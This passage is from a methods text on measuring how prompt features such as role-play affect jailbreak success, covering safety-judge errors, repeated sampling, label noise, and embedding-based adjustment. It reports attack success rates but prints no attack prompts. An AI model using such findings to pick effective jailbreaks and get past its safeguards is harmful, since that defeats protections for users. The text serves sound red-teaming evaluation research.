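There is good evidence that judges' errors depend on the prompt. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese prompts built with 21 techniques. One judge, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of safe responses overall but at least 98.6% of safe responses to three kinds of role-based prompt. When prompts hid a harmful message in the arrangement of the text, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses. Stronger models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts audited samples of them.

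Fictional framing can instead lead a judge to undercount compliance. In Bin Safi's data, Llama 3.3-70B agreed with 40 of the 45 compliance labels that a reference judge gave to responses to past-tense prompts, but with only 2 of 26 for fictional framing. An analyst who relied on Llama would conclude that fictional framing rarely works. The judging instructions list deflection into fiction or role-play as a form of evasion, which may lead a judge to mistake a harmful story for a harmless one. The reference judge is also a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two models, and some of the errors may be the reference judge's.

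Showing the judge the bare request instead of the full prompt, as the StrongREJECT instructions do, prevents role-play in the prompt from directly influencing the label. But the judge still has to read the response, which may itself be a story and could influence the label too.

### One response or many

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next. The potential outcomes $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are therefore better treated as probabilities of compliance than as fixed yes-or-no values.

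Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests, unchanged, 100 times, using the default randomness setting of a popular tool for running models. The three judges had found no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses, keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests, and Qwen3-30B for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated that about 42% of requests had succeeded at least once.

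Part of this rise is real. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $K$ attempts is $1-0.99^K$, which reaches about 60% at 90 attempts. But false positives accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of non-compliant responses as compliant would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if the model never complied.

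Counting a request as a success when any of several responses succeeds also changes the effect under study. A feature that raises the chance of compliance from 1% to 2% has an effect of 1 percentage point on a single attempt and 24 points over 50 attempts. A feature that raises the chance from 20% to 40% has an effect of 20 points on a single attempt but almost none over 50, because nearly every request succeeds with or without the feature.

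When one jailbreak gets more attempts than another, the difference in success can be mistaken for an effect of wording. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and a fictional scenario scored 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The new limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could make. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest repeatedly sampling responses to the unchanged request as a baseline. On Llama 2-7B, 50 samples at a high randomness setting succeeded for 83% of requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak method, although the two studies used different judges.

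One response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of a feature's average effect on a single attempt, and collecting more responses per prompt removes only part of the noise. Suppose that 60% of prompts never succeed and the others succeed half the time, so the average success rate is 20%. With 100 prompts and one response each, the estimate of that average has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Collecting 20 responses per prompt reduces the standard error to 2.5 points, while using 400 different prompts with one response each reduces it to 2.0 points with a fifth as many responses. Repetition helps more when a study tests the same request with and without the feature, because differences between requests then largely cancel and sampling noise makes up more of the remaining variation.

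### The shortage of statistical tests

Few studies check whether chance could explain their results. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that four used statistical methods, only two of them to analyse variation in attack success. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment and make no claim of statistical significance.

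Machado and colleagues also tested seven open models with 520 harmful requests. They switched three parts of the prompt on and off: a message telling the model to be cautious, an instruction about how to begin the reply, and an attack such as encoding the request. A judge scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, to check whether differences exceeded chance. For encoded requests, removing the cautionary message raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 22% to 31% (p = 0.01). On one version of Zephyr, the rate fell from 11.7% to 10.4%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). Encoding the requests lowered the success rate on that version from 20% to 11.7% but raised it on another version from 80% to 96%. The two versions share a base model but differ in their training, so an effect measured on one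 model may be reversed on another.

The Mann–Whitney test assumes two independent sets of responses, but here the same 520 requests appear in both. A paired test would use the data better by comparing the two responses to each request. Neither test detects a biased judge. With 520 prompts in each group, the 8 spurious points in the earlier example are about three standard errors, so they would appear highly significant. Testing many features also creates false findings. Pan and colleagues labelled 37 features, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two significant effects even if none existed.

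### Errors in labelling the feature

Suppose the annotator sometimes mislabels role-play, but no more often when the model complied than when it refused. The prompts labelled as role-play are then a mixture. Let $PPV$ be the share of them that really use role-play, and let $NPV$ be the share of the remaining prompts that really do not. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the compliance rates of prompts that truly have and lack the feature, then

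$$\text{observed gap}=(PPV+NPV-1)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

In the thousand invented prompts from the first section, the raw gap was 23 points. If the annotator correctly labels 90% of the prompts with role-play and 90% of those without it, $PPV$ and $NPV$ are both 0.9 and the raw gap shrinks to 18.4 points. The gap shrinks more when the feature is rare. If only a tenth of the prompts used role-play, half of the role-play labels would be wrong, and a 23-point gap would shrink to 11.2.

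Mislabelling shrinks the estimated effect of role-play even more after adjusting for prompt length. Because 80% of long prompts use role-play, 31% of the long prompts labelled as lacking it actually have it. Likewise, many short prompts labelled as having role-play actually lack it. These errors reduce the adjusted effect by a third, from 5 points to 3.3, compared with a fifth for the raw gap.

Errors in labelling a confounder tend to leave some confounding behind. Consider a version of the example with imperative tone in place of length and the same compliance rates, where the role-play labels are perfect but 10% of the tone labels are wrong. Each group labelled by tone still contains prompts of both tones, in different proportions with and without role-play. As a result, the adjusted effect is 13.4 points instead of 5.

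These calculations assume that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. An annotator who knows that a prompt succeeded may search it harder for tricks, which would make the tricks look effective. Hiding the responses from annotators prevents this.

### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

If people label a random sample of responses, the analyst can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the earlier equation for the true rate. With $\hat p$ as the rate the judge reports, the result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

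$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\hat p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for this estimator and a way to allocate the hand labels that shortens it. In the example with 8 spurious points, the correction gives (28 − 15)/0.65 = 20% with role-play and (20 − 5)/0.75 = 20% without it, so the false effect disappears. This works only because the correction uses each group's own error rates. Applying the average false-positive rate of 10% to both groups would give 25.7% and 14.3%, increasing the false effect from 8 to 11.4 points.

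Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger in real data when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers and the formula divides by $J$.

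A method called PPI++ avoids dividing by $J$. It starts from the hand-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on the hand-labelled sample. In Fiedler's biology comparison it recovered the right sign but overestimated the difference, at 14.9 points. The same idea extends to errors in the feature and the confounders if people label all of these, along with compliance, for a random sample of prompts:

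$$\hat\tau=\hat\tau_{\text{hand}}+\lambda\,\big(\hat\tau_{\text{machine, all}}-\hat\tau_{\text{machine, sample}}\big).$$

Each $\hat\tau$ is the adjusted effect computed from the labels and prompts named in its subscript. Suppose the hand labels give an effect of 7 points on the sample, while the machine labels give 16 points on the sample and 13.4 on the whole collection. The machine labels suggest that the effect in the sample is 2.6 points too large by chance, so with $\lambda=1$ the estimate is $7-2.6=4.4$ points. The machine's systematic errors affect both terms in the bracket and cancel on average, even when they depend on the feature. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the noise in the estimate, and it should be near zero when the machine labels are uninformative.

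Hand labels contain errors too. Pairs of Bin Safi's annotators agreed on 85% of responses from one model and 79% from another. Hand labels from one target model are also a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and target model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), one judge's agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for responses from Llama 3.1-8B and 0.12 for those from Qwen3-8B. A study of role-play therefore needs hand-labelled responses from its own target model, to prompts with and without role-play, and a small sample may not be enough. With 100 hand-labelled non-compliant responses in each group, false-positive rates of 5% and 15% differ by 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. In the example above, the spurious effect could then be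 from about 1 to 15 points.

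## Why adjusting for raw embeddings biases the estimate

Even with correct labels for which prompts use role-play and which responses complied, the analyst must choose what to adjust for. An embedding of the whole prompt is attractive because it captures properties the analyst has not thought of, but it also captures role-play.

### Too little of the text or too much

In the thousand invented prompts from the first section, adjusting for length reduces the gap from 23 points to the true effect of 5. Suppose the analyst instead adjusts for a vector that records both length and whether the prompt uses role-play. To estimate the effect of role-play among long prompts, the analyst must compare long role-play prompts with prompts that have the same vector but no role-play. No such prompts exist, because the vector records role-play. The collection has 100 long prompts without role-play, but their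 vector is different, so the analyst can't use them for this comparison.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* formalizes the problem. Let $X$ be an embedding that contains all the relevant information about a text, and let $X^{\perp}$ be that information without the feature. Adjusting for $X^{\perp}$ would give the correct estimate if overlap holds. But the analyst observes only $X$, which reveals the feature and so breaks overlap. A weaker embedding may capture the feature poorly enough to restore overlap, but it is likely to capture the confounders poorly too.

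Neubrander and colleagues call this the confounder trap. They argue that a representation must retain everything about the confounders that matters for the outcome while also preserving overlap. An embedding that summarises the text better is more likely to retain this information but violate overlap.

### How accurate prediction limits overlap

Neubrander and colleagues also prove a bound that links overlap to how well the embedding predicts the feature. Let $e$ be a prompt's propensity score given its embedding. The best possible guess is that the prompt has the feature if $e$ is above one half and lacks it otherwise. This guess is wrong with probability $\min(e,1-e)$, so the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is

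$$R=E[\min(e,1-e)].$$

Choose a margin $\alpha$ below one half, such as 0.1, and let $s$ be the share of prompts with scores between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The proof takes three steps:

1. For each prompt in this band, the best guess is wrong with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. These prompts therefore contribute at least $\alpha s$ to the average error, and the other prompts cannot contribute less than zero.
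3. So $R\ge\alpha s$, which rearranges to

$$s\le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

If the embedding reveals the feature exactly, $R$ is 0 and no prompt has a score inside the band, whatever the margin.

The bound is useful because any classifier has an error rate of at least $R$. If a classifier trained on embeddings mislabels 1% of new prompts, then at most about 10% of prompts can have true scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The analyst can check this before looking at any of the target model's responses.

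The error rate also needs a benchmark, because the confounders alone can partly predict the feature. In the invented collection, guessing role-play for every long prompt and no role-play for every short one is wrong 20% of the time. If length is the only confounder, an embedding with a 2% error rate must contain information about role-play that adjustment doesn't need. Neubrander and colleagues take an error rate close to the benchmark as a sign that the representation has captured the confounders faithfully, but an embedding could also reach that rate by missing some of the length information and making up the lost accuracy with some information about role-play.

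### A noisy copy of the feature

A simple example shows how quickly overlap disappears. Half the prompts use role-play, and one embedding coordinate $C$ equals the feature plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. It is centred on 1 for role-play prompts and on 0 for the rest. By Bayes' rule, the propensity score is

$$e(c)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(c-\tfrac12)/\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The score lies between 0.1 and 0.9 when $c$ is within $\sigma^2\ln 9 \approx 2.2\sigma^2$ of 0.5. For $\sigma=0.25$, that range is 0.36 to 0.64. A role-play prompt falls in it only if noise lowers the prompt's coordinate by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

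| Noise ($\sigma$) | Lowest possible error | Bound on share in [0.1, 0.9] | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | above 100% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | above 100% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.125 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.009% |

The bound is uninformative in the first two rows, even though almost half the prompts in the second row have extreme scores. So although a small bound guarantees that overlap is poor, a larger one is not evidence that overlap is good.

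Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and weak traces of the feature add up. If $d$ coordinates each equal the feature plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt d$. If $\sigma = 5$, a single coordinate predicts role-play with 54% accuracy. The average of 384 coordinates, the number in the embeddings that Shen and colleagues computed for their jailbreak prompts, predicts it with 97.5% accuracy, and only about 7.5% of prompts have scores in the band. Coordinates in real embeddings are correlated, so combining them may improve accuracy less, but an analyst who tests coordinates one by one could easily miss the problem.

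The same arithmetic applies to any large set of covariates. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show that if every score stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, there is a limit to how much the covariate means can differ between the two groups on average. This limit tightens as the number of covariates grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that with many covariates, the groups' means have to be nearly equal on average. Role-play prompts and other prompts are unlikely to be that similar.

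### What happens to each estimator

In the Gaussian example, no score is exactly 0 or 1. If the coordinate has no other connection to the outcome, an analyst with unlimited data and the right model would still recover the true effect. With limited data, the result depends on the estimator.

With inverse propensity weighting, every role-play prompt would have a weight of 2 if we had no information about the feature, and the average squared weight would be 4. With the noisy copy, the average squared weight is $3+e^{1/\sigma^2}$, which is 5.7 for noise of 1, about 58 for noise of 0.5 and about 8.9 million for noise of 0.25. The last figure comes almost entirely from prompts too rare to appear in a real sample. In a sample of 500 role-play prompts at that noise level, the median weight would be 1.0003 and the largest around 60. The average weight should be 2, so that the 500 prompts can represent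 all 1,000, but it would usually fall well short.

As the embedding reveals the feature more completely, even the occasional large weight disappears. Every role-play prompt in the invented collection then has a score near 1 and a weight near 1, and every other prompt also has a weight near 1. If the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, as Neubrander and colleagues do, the estimate is 54% minus 31%, which is the raw gap of 23 points again. If the analyst divides by 1,000 instead, the estimate is 11.5 points. Capping the scores at 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't change the first estimate, because every prompt then has the same weight of 1.11.

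Tierney, Katta and colleagues ran into both problems in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (2025). They used political arguments for which they knew the effect of expressing humility, and introduced confounding by selecting texts partly for their respectfulness. When they adjusted for a language-model representation, all 100 simulated data sets for each of six outcomes contained a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the doubly robust estimate was undefined. After they capped the extreme scores or dropped those texts, the estimates resembled the raw difference in means.

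**Outcome regression.** This method has no weights to go wrong, but it must predict how role-play prompts would have fared without role-play. If the coordinate copies the feature exactly, the analyst sees 31% compliance where both are 0 and 54% where both are 1. At least three equations fit these data perfectly:

$$31+23T,\qquad 31+23C,\qquad 31+40T-17C.$$

The three models fit the data equally well but imply effects of 23, 0 and 40 points, so the estimate depends on the form of the model and how the analyst fits it. Gui and Veitch warn that a model may ignore the treatment and predict from the text alone. They prevent this by fitting separate predictors for texts with and without the feature. The predictor for prompts without role-play must then make predictions for embeddings unlike any it was fitted on.

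Extrapolation can succeed if the model has the right form. In one of Neubrander and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was 0.5. The raw gap overstated it by 0.11, weighting with a representation that revealed the treatment by 0.09, and outcome regression by only 0.02. The regression was linear in the text's topics, as were the simulated outcomes, but we can't assume that compliance is a linear function of an embedding.

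With hundreds of embedding coordinates, analysts usually penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares. Suppose that role-play raises compliance by 5 points, that there is no confounding, and that one coordinate is an exact copy of the role-play feature, with the same scale and penalty. Any two coefficients that add up to 5 fit the data equally well, but putting everything on the feature gives a penalty proportional to $5^2+0^2=25$, while an equal split gives one proportional to $2.5^2+2.5^2=12.5$. With a small penalty, the estimated effect of role-play is therefore about 2.5 points. With nine copies, it is about 0.5 points. A single copy with twice the scale lowers the estimate to about 1 point, because the copy needs only half the coefficient to contribute the same amount to the prediction.

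Penalising only the embedding coordinates prevents the split, but it can bring back the confounding. In the invented collection, the share of long prompts is 0.6 higher with role-play than without it, so the estimated effect of role-play is $23-0.6b$, where $b$ is the coefficient on length. The correct $b$ is 30, which gives an estimate of 5 points. If the penalty shrinks $b$ to 15, the estimate rises to 14 points.

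Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, call this regularisation-induced confounding. They show that the bias depends on how strongly the control variables affect the outcome and how closely they are related to the treatment, not on the size of the true effect. In one simulation with 1,000 observations and a true effect of 0.1, shrinking only the controls overstated the effect by 0.048 on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 35% of the time. Ordinary regression had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. The data met every causal assumption, so the penalty alone caused the error. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) extends the warning to flexible tree models, especially where the controls explain most of the outcome and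 the treatment effect is modest.

**Regression on residuals.** A popular method first predicts both the outcome and the feature from the embedding, then relates the two sets of prediction errors to each other. If the embedding reveals the feature, there is hardly any error left to use. Suppose the true effect is 5 and the predicted probability of role-play is 0.98 for prompts with it and 0.02 for the rest. The feature's errors are then 0.02 in size and the corresponding part of the outcome's errors is 0.1. With a small ridge penalty of 0.0016 per observation, the estimate is

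$$\frac{0.1\times0.02}{0.02^2+0.0016}=1.$$

If the embedding carried no information about role-play, the feature's errors would be 0.5 in size and the same penalty would give an estimate of 4.97.

This may explain the results in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, which used a method of this type with a regularised final step. The true average effect was 5 in every simulation, but adjusting for raw embeddings produced an average absolute bias of about 4, which is consistent with estimates close to 1. The researchers simulated the outcomes from versions of the same embeddings with the feature's trace removed, so the raw embeddings contained nearly all the information needed to remove confounding. Missing confounders are therefore unlikely to account for much of the bias.

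### The direction of the bias and the size of the embedding

Adjusting for raw embeddings can overstate or understate an effect, as the examples above show, so an analyst cannot treat the estimate as a lower limit. When weighting falls back to the raw gap, it overstates the effect of role-play by 18 points, because role-play prompts are longer and long prompts succeed more often. If role-play prompts were mostly short, the same failure would understate the effect. Ridge regression with a copy of the feature pulls the estimate towards zero regardless of the confounding.

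Even the way an estimator handles extreme scores can change the sign of its bias. In simulations with real Amazon reviews, Neubrander and colleagues applied an existing language-model estimator to continuous outcomes. With weak confounding, its bias was −0.107 when they discarded reviews with extreme scores and +0.142 when they capped the scores instead. With strong confounding, the biases were −0.161 and +0.163.

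A larger embedding model can make the problem worse. It may represent role-play more sharply, which corresponds to moving down the rows of the Gaussian table, and it may have more coordinates, so that weak traces of role-play can add up across them. More covariates can also cause problems with the fitting method. *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2021) shows that as the number of covariates grows from 1 to 10 to 50, a standard prior for tree models comes to put nearly all its weight on there being almost no confounding. The analyst therefore starts with a strong, unintended assumption that the data must outweigh.

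The evidence that model size itself matters is weaker. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, the largest of three embedding models, EmbeddingGemma-300M, had the largest average bias, at 4.43. But the smallest, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had slightly more bias than the middle one (3.99 against 3.80), and results varied widely within each model. Tierney and colleagues found that weighting based on word counts consistently gave estimates close to the true effect, while two methods based on language models did not. Word counts happened to capture the confounder in that study. They would do worse with a confounder that depends on context, such as irony, so a larger model may still be worth using if the analyst can remove information about the feature from its embeddings.

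### Treatment leakage

A similar problem arises when the text is used only as a source of confounders. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson, 2022) defines treatment leakage as a text depending on the treatment after the confounders are held fixed. A policy document might describe a country's economic problems, which are confounders, and also mention the programme whose effect the analyst wants to measure. If the treatment is role-play, comments under a shared jailbreak prompt could reveal how experienced its writer is, but might also call it a role-play attack. An embedding of the prompt itself is the extreme case of leakage, because the role-play is part of the prompt's text.

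Daoud and colleagues tested this on computer-generated documents in which some paragraphs reflected a hidden confounder and others reflected the treatment. The true effect was 5. Leaving out the hidden confounder gave an estimate of −2.3. Weighting by scores estimated from the full documents gave −7.0, so using the text was worse than ignoring it. The estimated scores clustered near 0 and 1, so the weighted estimate resembled the unweighted one. The same estimator gave 4.9 with the true scores. The study used a single simulated design, so the size of the error may differ in other data.

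Leakage can also introduce bias where there was none, because an embedding coordinate may mix the feature with another property. Suppose role-play raises compliance by 5 points and an imperative tone raises it by 20, and each occurs in half of the prompts, independently of the other. Suppose also that one coordinate equals the number of these two properties present in the prompt.

| | Coordinate | Compliance |
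|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30% |
| Tone only | 1 | 50% |
| Role-play only | 1 | 35% |
| Both | 2 | 55% |

The raw gap is 45% minus 40%, which is the correct 5 points. Adjusting for the coordinate leaves only one comparison, between the two kinds of prompt with a value of 1. In that comparison, role-play appears to lower compliance by 15 points because the prompts with role-play are the ones without an imperative tone. Statisticians call this collider bias. A second coordinate that recorded tone alone would remove the bias, but the two coordinates together would determine exactly whether a prompt uses role-play.

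In this example, role-play is unrelated to tone, as it would be if a researcher had assigned it at random. Randomisation therefore does not prevent the bias if the researcher adjusts for an embedding of the finished prompt. Adjusting for an embedding computed before role-play is added would not cause this bias.

Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, studied leakage in data from a randomised email marketing experiment. Their model ranked customers by how much the treatment would help them. They added an artificial variable whose correlation with the treatment was 0.70. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.74 in the training data but only about 0.06 in the evaluation data. On a scale where random ranking scores 0, the model scored −0.066. It scored −0.075 with weight decay, a general penalty similar to ridge regression, and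 0.113 with a penalty aimed specifically at treatment information. These results suggest that ordinary shrinkage won't remove a leaked treatment, but the scores are only rough evidence of how well each model ranks real effects, because the comparison covers only five runs and the evaluation data still contained the artificial variable.

### Overlap in practice

Neubrander and colleagues report the most extreme diagnostic, from a simulation with topic models, which describe each document by the share of its words that comes from each topic. Two of the 20 topics consisted of words that defined the treatment. When the researchers estimated propensity scores from all 20 shares, an average of 99.98% of documents had scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the most favourable of 1,000 runs, the figure was 96.2%. After they deleted the defining words and fitted the topics again, the average fell to 1.7%,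 which shows that the original topic shares had obscured overlap in the confounders. The simulation made the problem about as severe as possible, because treated documents never used the control topic and control documents never used the treatment topic.

In the Amazon simulations, the feature was whether a review used positive or negative words. With the existing language-model estimator, the median share of reviews with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 was only 2% to 6%, depending on the setting. This low share is hard to interpret because about 87% of the reviews were positive, so even a representation with no information about tone would give each one a score of 0.87, close to the upper limit of 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues also point out that a score outside this range can reflect genuine confounding. At least 85% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1, which is stronger evidence, although part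 of this may come from the random forest that produced them, which gives a score of exactly 1 whenever every tree gives a probability of 1.

Overlap was better on real complaints to a US consumer protection agency, where the feature was hedged rather than confident language. The same estimator gave 71% of complaints a score inside the band. Overlap evidently depends on the feature and the text as well as the method.

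*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* measured how accurately a classifier could predict the feature from the embeddings of texts it had not seen. With raw embeddings, the predictions were almost perfect across three data sets, three text-generating models and three embedding models. By the bound above, almost every text must then have a score close to 0 or 1. But the task was easier than classifying ordinary prompts, because the researchers used only the fifth of texts in which the feature was strongest and the fifth in which it was weakest. A collection in which many prompts have half-developed characters would be harder to classify.

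An estimate can also be inaccurate when overlap is good. In Tierney and colleagues' simulations, the language-model scores fell inside the band for 67% to 85% of texts, depending on the outcome, and the scores based on word counts did so for 83%. Overlap was therefore similar for some outcomes, but only the estimates based on word counts were accurate. Tierney and colleagues suspect that the language model's representation also missed the confounders. Its scores would then vary for reasons unrelated to confounding, which an overlap check can't detect.

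### Is the violation only apparent?

Gui and Veitch argue that the overlap violation is only apparent. The full text always reveals the feature, but adjustment requires only the parts of the text that carry the confounders. Among prompts with the same confounders, some may use role-play and others not. In the invented collection, for example, anyone reading the prompts could tell which ones use role-play, but the propensity scores given length are 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 1 and 0.

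The argument is sound, and Neubrander and colleagues also assume that the confounders themselves overlap. It is a reason to replace the raw embedding with a different representation, as Gui and Veitch go on to do. But it does not justify adjusting for the raw embedding, because nothing in the embedding separates the parts that carry confounders from the parts that carry only the feature.

The assumption may also be false for a given collection. Attackers copy prompts that work, so if a popular template combines role-play with length and commands, the collection may contain few long, commanding prompts without role-play. No representation that keeps the confounders can repair this. Scores from a raw embedding don't show whether the embedding or the collection caused the violation. Suppose half the prompts have a score of 0.99. If length, tone and topic alone would give them a score of 0.7,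 the embedding caused the violation. If those confounders would give them 0.98, the collection has too few comparable prompts without role-play. Checking this requires measuring the confounders separately, which the embedding was meant to avoid.

Discarding the prompts with extreme scores and analysing the rest is not enough either. The remaining prompts are those whose embeddings leave some doubt about whether they use role-play. In real text, many of these will be borderline cases, such as a prompt that gives the model a job title and never mentions it again. An estimate based on them is weak evidence about the effect of the elaborate characters in the discarded prompts.

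## Training a representation to carry only what adjustment needs

A raw embedding doesn't work for adjustment because it encodes role-play along with everything else. The analyst needs a representation that keeps length, tone and topic but drops information that only indicates whether the prompt uses role-play. Nobody can sort an embedding's coordinates this way by hand, so researchers train a representation to predict certain quantities and rely on the training to discard the rest.

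### Keeping what predicts treatment and outcome

Veitch and colleagues point out that adjustment can ignore any part of a text that predicts only the treatment or only the outcome. If a prompt's topic influences whether its writer uses role-play but doesn't affect compliance, leaving topic out does no harm. The analyst can also leave out spelling if it affects compliance but is the same with and without role-play. If the text contains all the confounders, Rosenbaum and Rubin's result lets the analyst adjust for any summary that preserves the propensity score. Veitch and colleagues add that preserving the expected outcomes with and without the treatment is also enough.

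To learn such a summary they adapt BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns a text $W$ into an embedding $\lambda$. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\big(Y-Q(T,\lambda)\big)^2+\text{CrossEntropy}\big(T,g(\lambda)\big)+L_{\text{language}}(W).$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the outcome, with separate predictors for treated and untreated texts. The second penalises the estimated propensity score $g$ for giving a low probability to the treatment that occurred. The third is BERT's ordinary training task of guessing hidden words. Veitch and colleagues keep it because people accept papers or upvote comments based on what the text means, so features that help a model process language should also help it capture confounders.

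They tested the method on real texts with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. For Reddit comments, the treatment was a label giving the commenter's gender, and for conference papers, it was the presence of a theorem. The table shows the estimates from outcome regression.

| | Reddit comments | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| No adjustment | 1.24 | 0.14 |
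| Fixed BERT embedding | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| Adapted embedding, no language task | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Adapted embedding, all three terms | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The fixed embedding did far worse than no adjustment. Adapting it removed most of the bias, but not in every setting. With little confounding and noisy outcomes, the unadjusted Reddit estimate of 0.99 was more accurate than the adapted ones, which were 1.50 and 2.07 depending on the estimator. On real acceptance decisions, adjustment reduced the apparent benefit of including a theorem from 21 percentage points to between 16 and 18.

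The method assumes that the treatment lies outside the text. This holds in the conference data, where an abstract may suggest that the paper has a theorem but does not determine whether it does. Veitch and colleagues leave the effects of "aspects of the writing itself" to future work. If the treatment is role-play, the second term in the objective becomes harmful. It is smallest when $g$ is 1 for every role-play prompt and 0 for every other prompt, so training rewards the embedding for encoding role-play, which it should discard. The method would suit a different question about jailbreaks, such as whether a cautionary message that a developer adds to some conversations lowers compliance. The message is separate from the user's prompt, so similar prompts can occur with and without it.

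### A feature measured with error

Pryzant and colleagues took up the case where the treatment is a property of the writing, and where the analyst knows it only from a word list or classifier. Consider texts that share the same confounders $Z$. Let $\Delta(Z)$ be the property's effect among them, and let $PPV(Z)$ and $NPV(Z)$ be the shares of their positive and negative labels that are correct. They show that adjusting for $Z$ with the noisy labels gives

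$$E\big[\Delta(Z)\,\big(PPV(Z)+NPV(Z)-1\big)\big].$$

This shrinkage reduced an adjusted effect from 5 points to 3.3 when a tenth of the role-play labels were wrong. They conclude that noisy labels can weaken an estimate but not reverse it if the labels are more accurate than chance and the property's effect has the same direction in every kind of text.

Jailbreak prompts may not meet the second condition, because adding role-play to a question sometimes makes the model refuse. Suppose role-play raises compliance by 10 points in half the prompts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, for an average of 2.5. If poor labels multiply the measured effect by 0.4 in the first half and good labels multiply it by 0.9 in the second, the estimate is (4 − 4.5)/2, or −0.25 points.

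TextCause has two stages. The first improves the labels. Word lists are usually right when they flag a property but miss many cases, so a classifier learns to predict the list's labels and then also flags unflagged texts that resemble flagged ones. It never removes a flag. In a test where the true effect was 15.5 points, this relabelling gave an estimate of 14.6, while replacing every label with the classifier's prediction gave 10.0. The second stage trains a small version of BERT to predict the outcome with and without the property, again alongside the hidden-word task, and averages the difference between the two predictions across texts. The published objective has no term for predicting the treatment, and the estimate does not use propensity scores.

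In their main experiment, Pryzant and colleagues estimated how much a positive review raises the chance of a click. They used 17,000 Amazon reviews of music and simulated the clicks, with product type as the confounder. True effects ranged from about 8 to 19 points across eight settings. After adjustment for product type, estimates from the word list missed by 4.4 points on average. Better labels alone cut the error to 2.5 points and adjusting for the text alone cut it to 2.4, but the two together cut it to 0.4. In a harder case, the true effect was −15 points, the word-list estimate was +6.3, and the TextCause estimate was +0.5, so TextCause removed the false positive but did not detect the large negative effect. No method did well once fewer than 80% of the labels were correct, and below 90% simpler methods sometimes beat TextCause.

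A study of role-play could start from a word list in this way, but it would need hand labels to check that the flagged prompts really use role-play, because the first stage doesn't remove any prompts flagged by mistake. Like outcome regression, it would also rely on extrapolated predictions.

### Adjusting for two predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch add a correction to those predictions. Their treatment-ignorant estimator, or TI-estimator, relies on the result that a summary is good enough if it preserves the two expected outcomes. The summary can then be the two numbers themselves:

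$$\eta(X)=\big(Q_0(X),\,Q_1(X)\big),$$

where $Q_0$ is the compliance predicted for a prompt without role-play and $Q_1$ the compliance predicted with it.

In the thousand invented prompts, every long prompt has the pair (55%, 60%) and every short one has (25%, 30%). The words that create the character affect which of the two outcomes the analyst observes, but they don't change the pair, because it contains both predictions. Role-play appears in 80% of prompts with the first pair and 20% of those with the second. Length alone would give the same propensity scores, so overlap has returned.

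The estimator works in three steps:

1. Train a language model with separate predictors for $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, using some of the prompts, and apply it to the others.
2. Estimate the propensity score $\hat g$ from the two predictions alone.
3. Combine them to estimate the effect on the $n_1$ prompts that have the feature:

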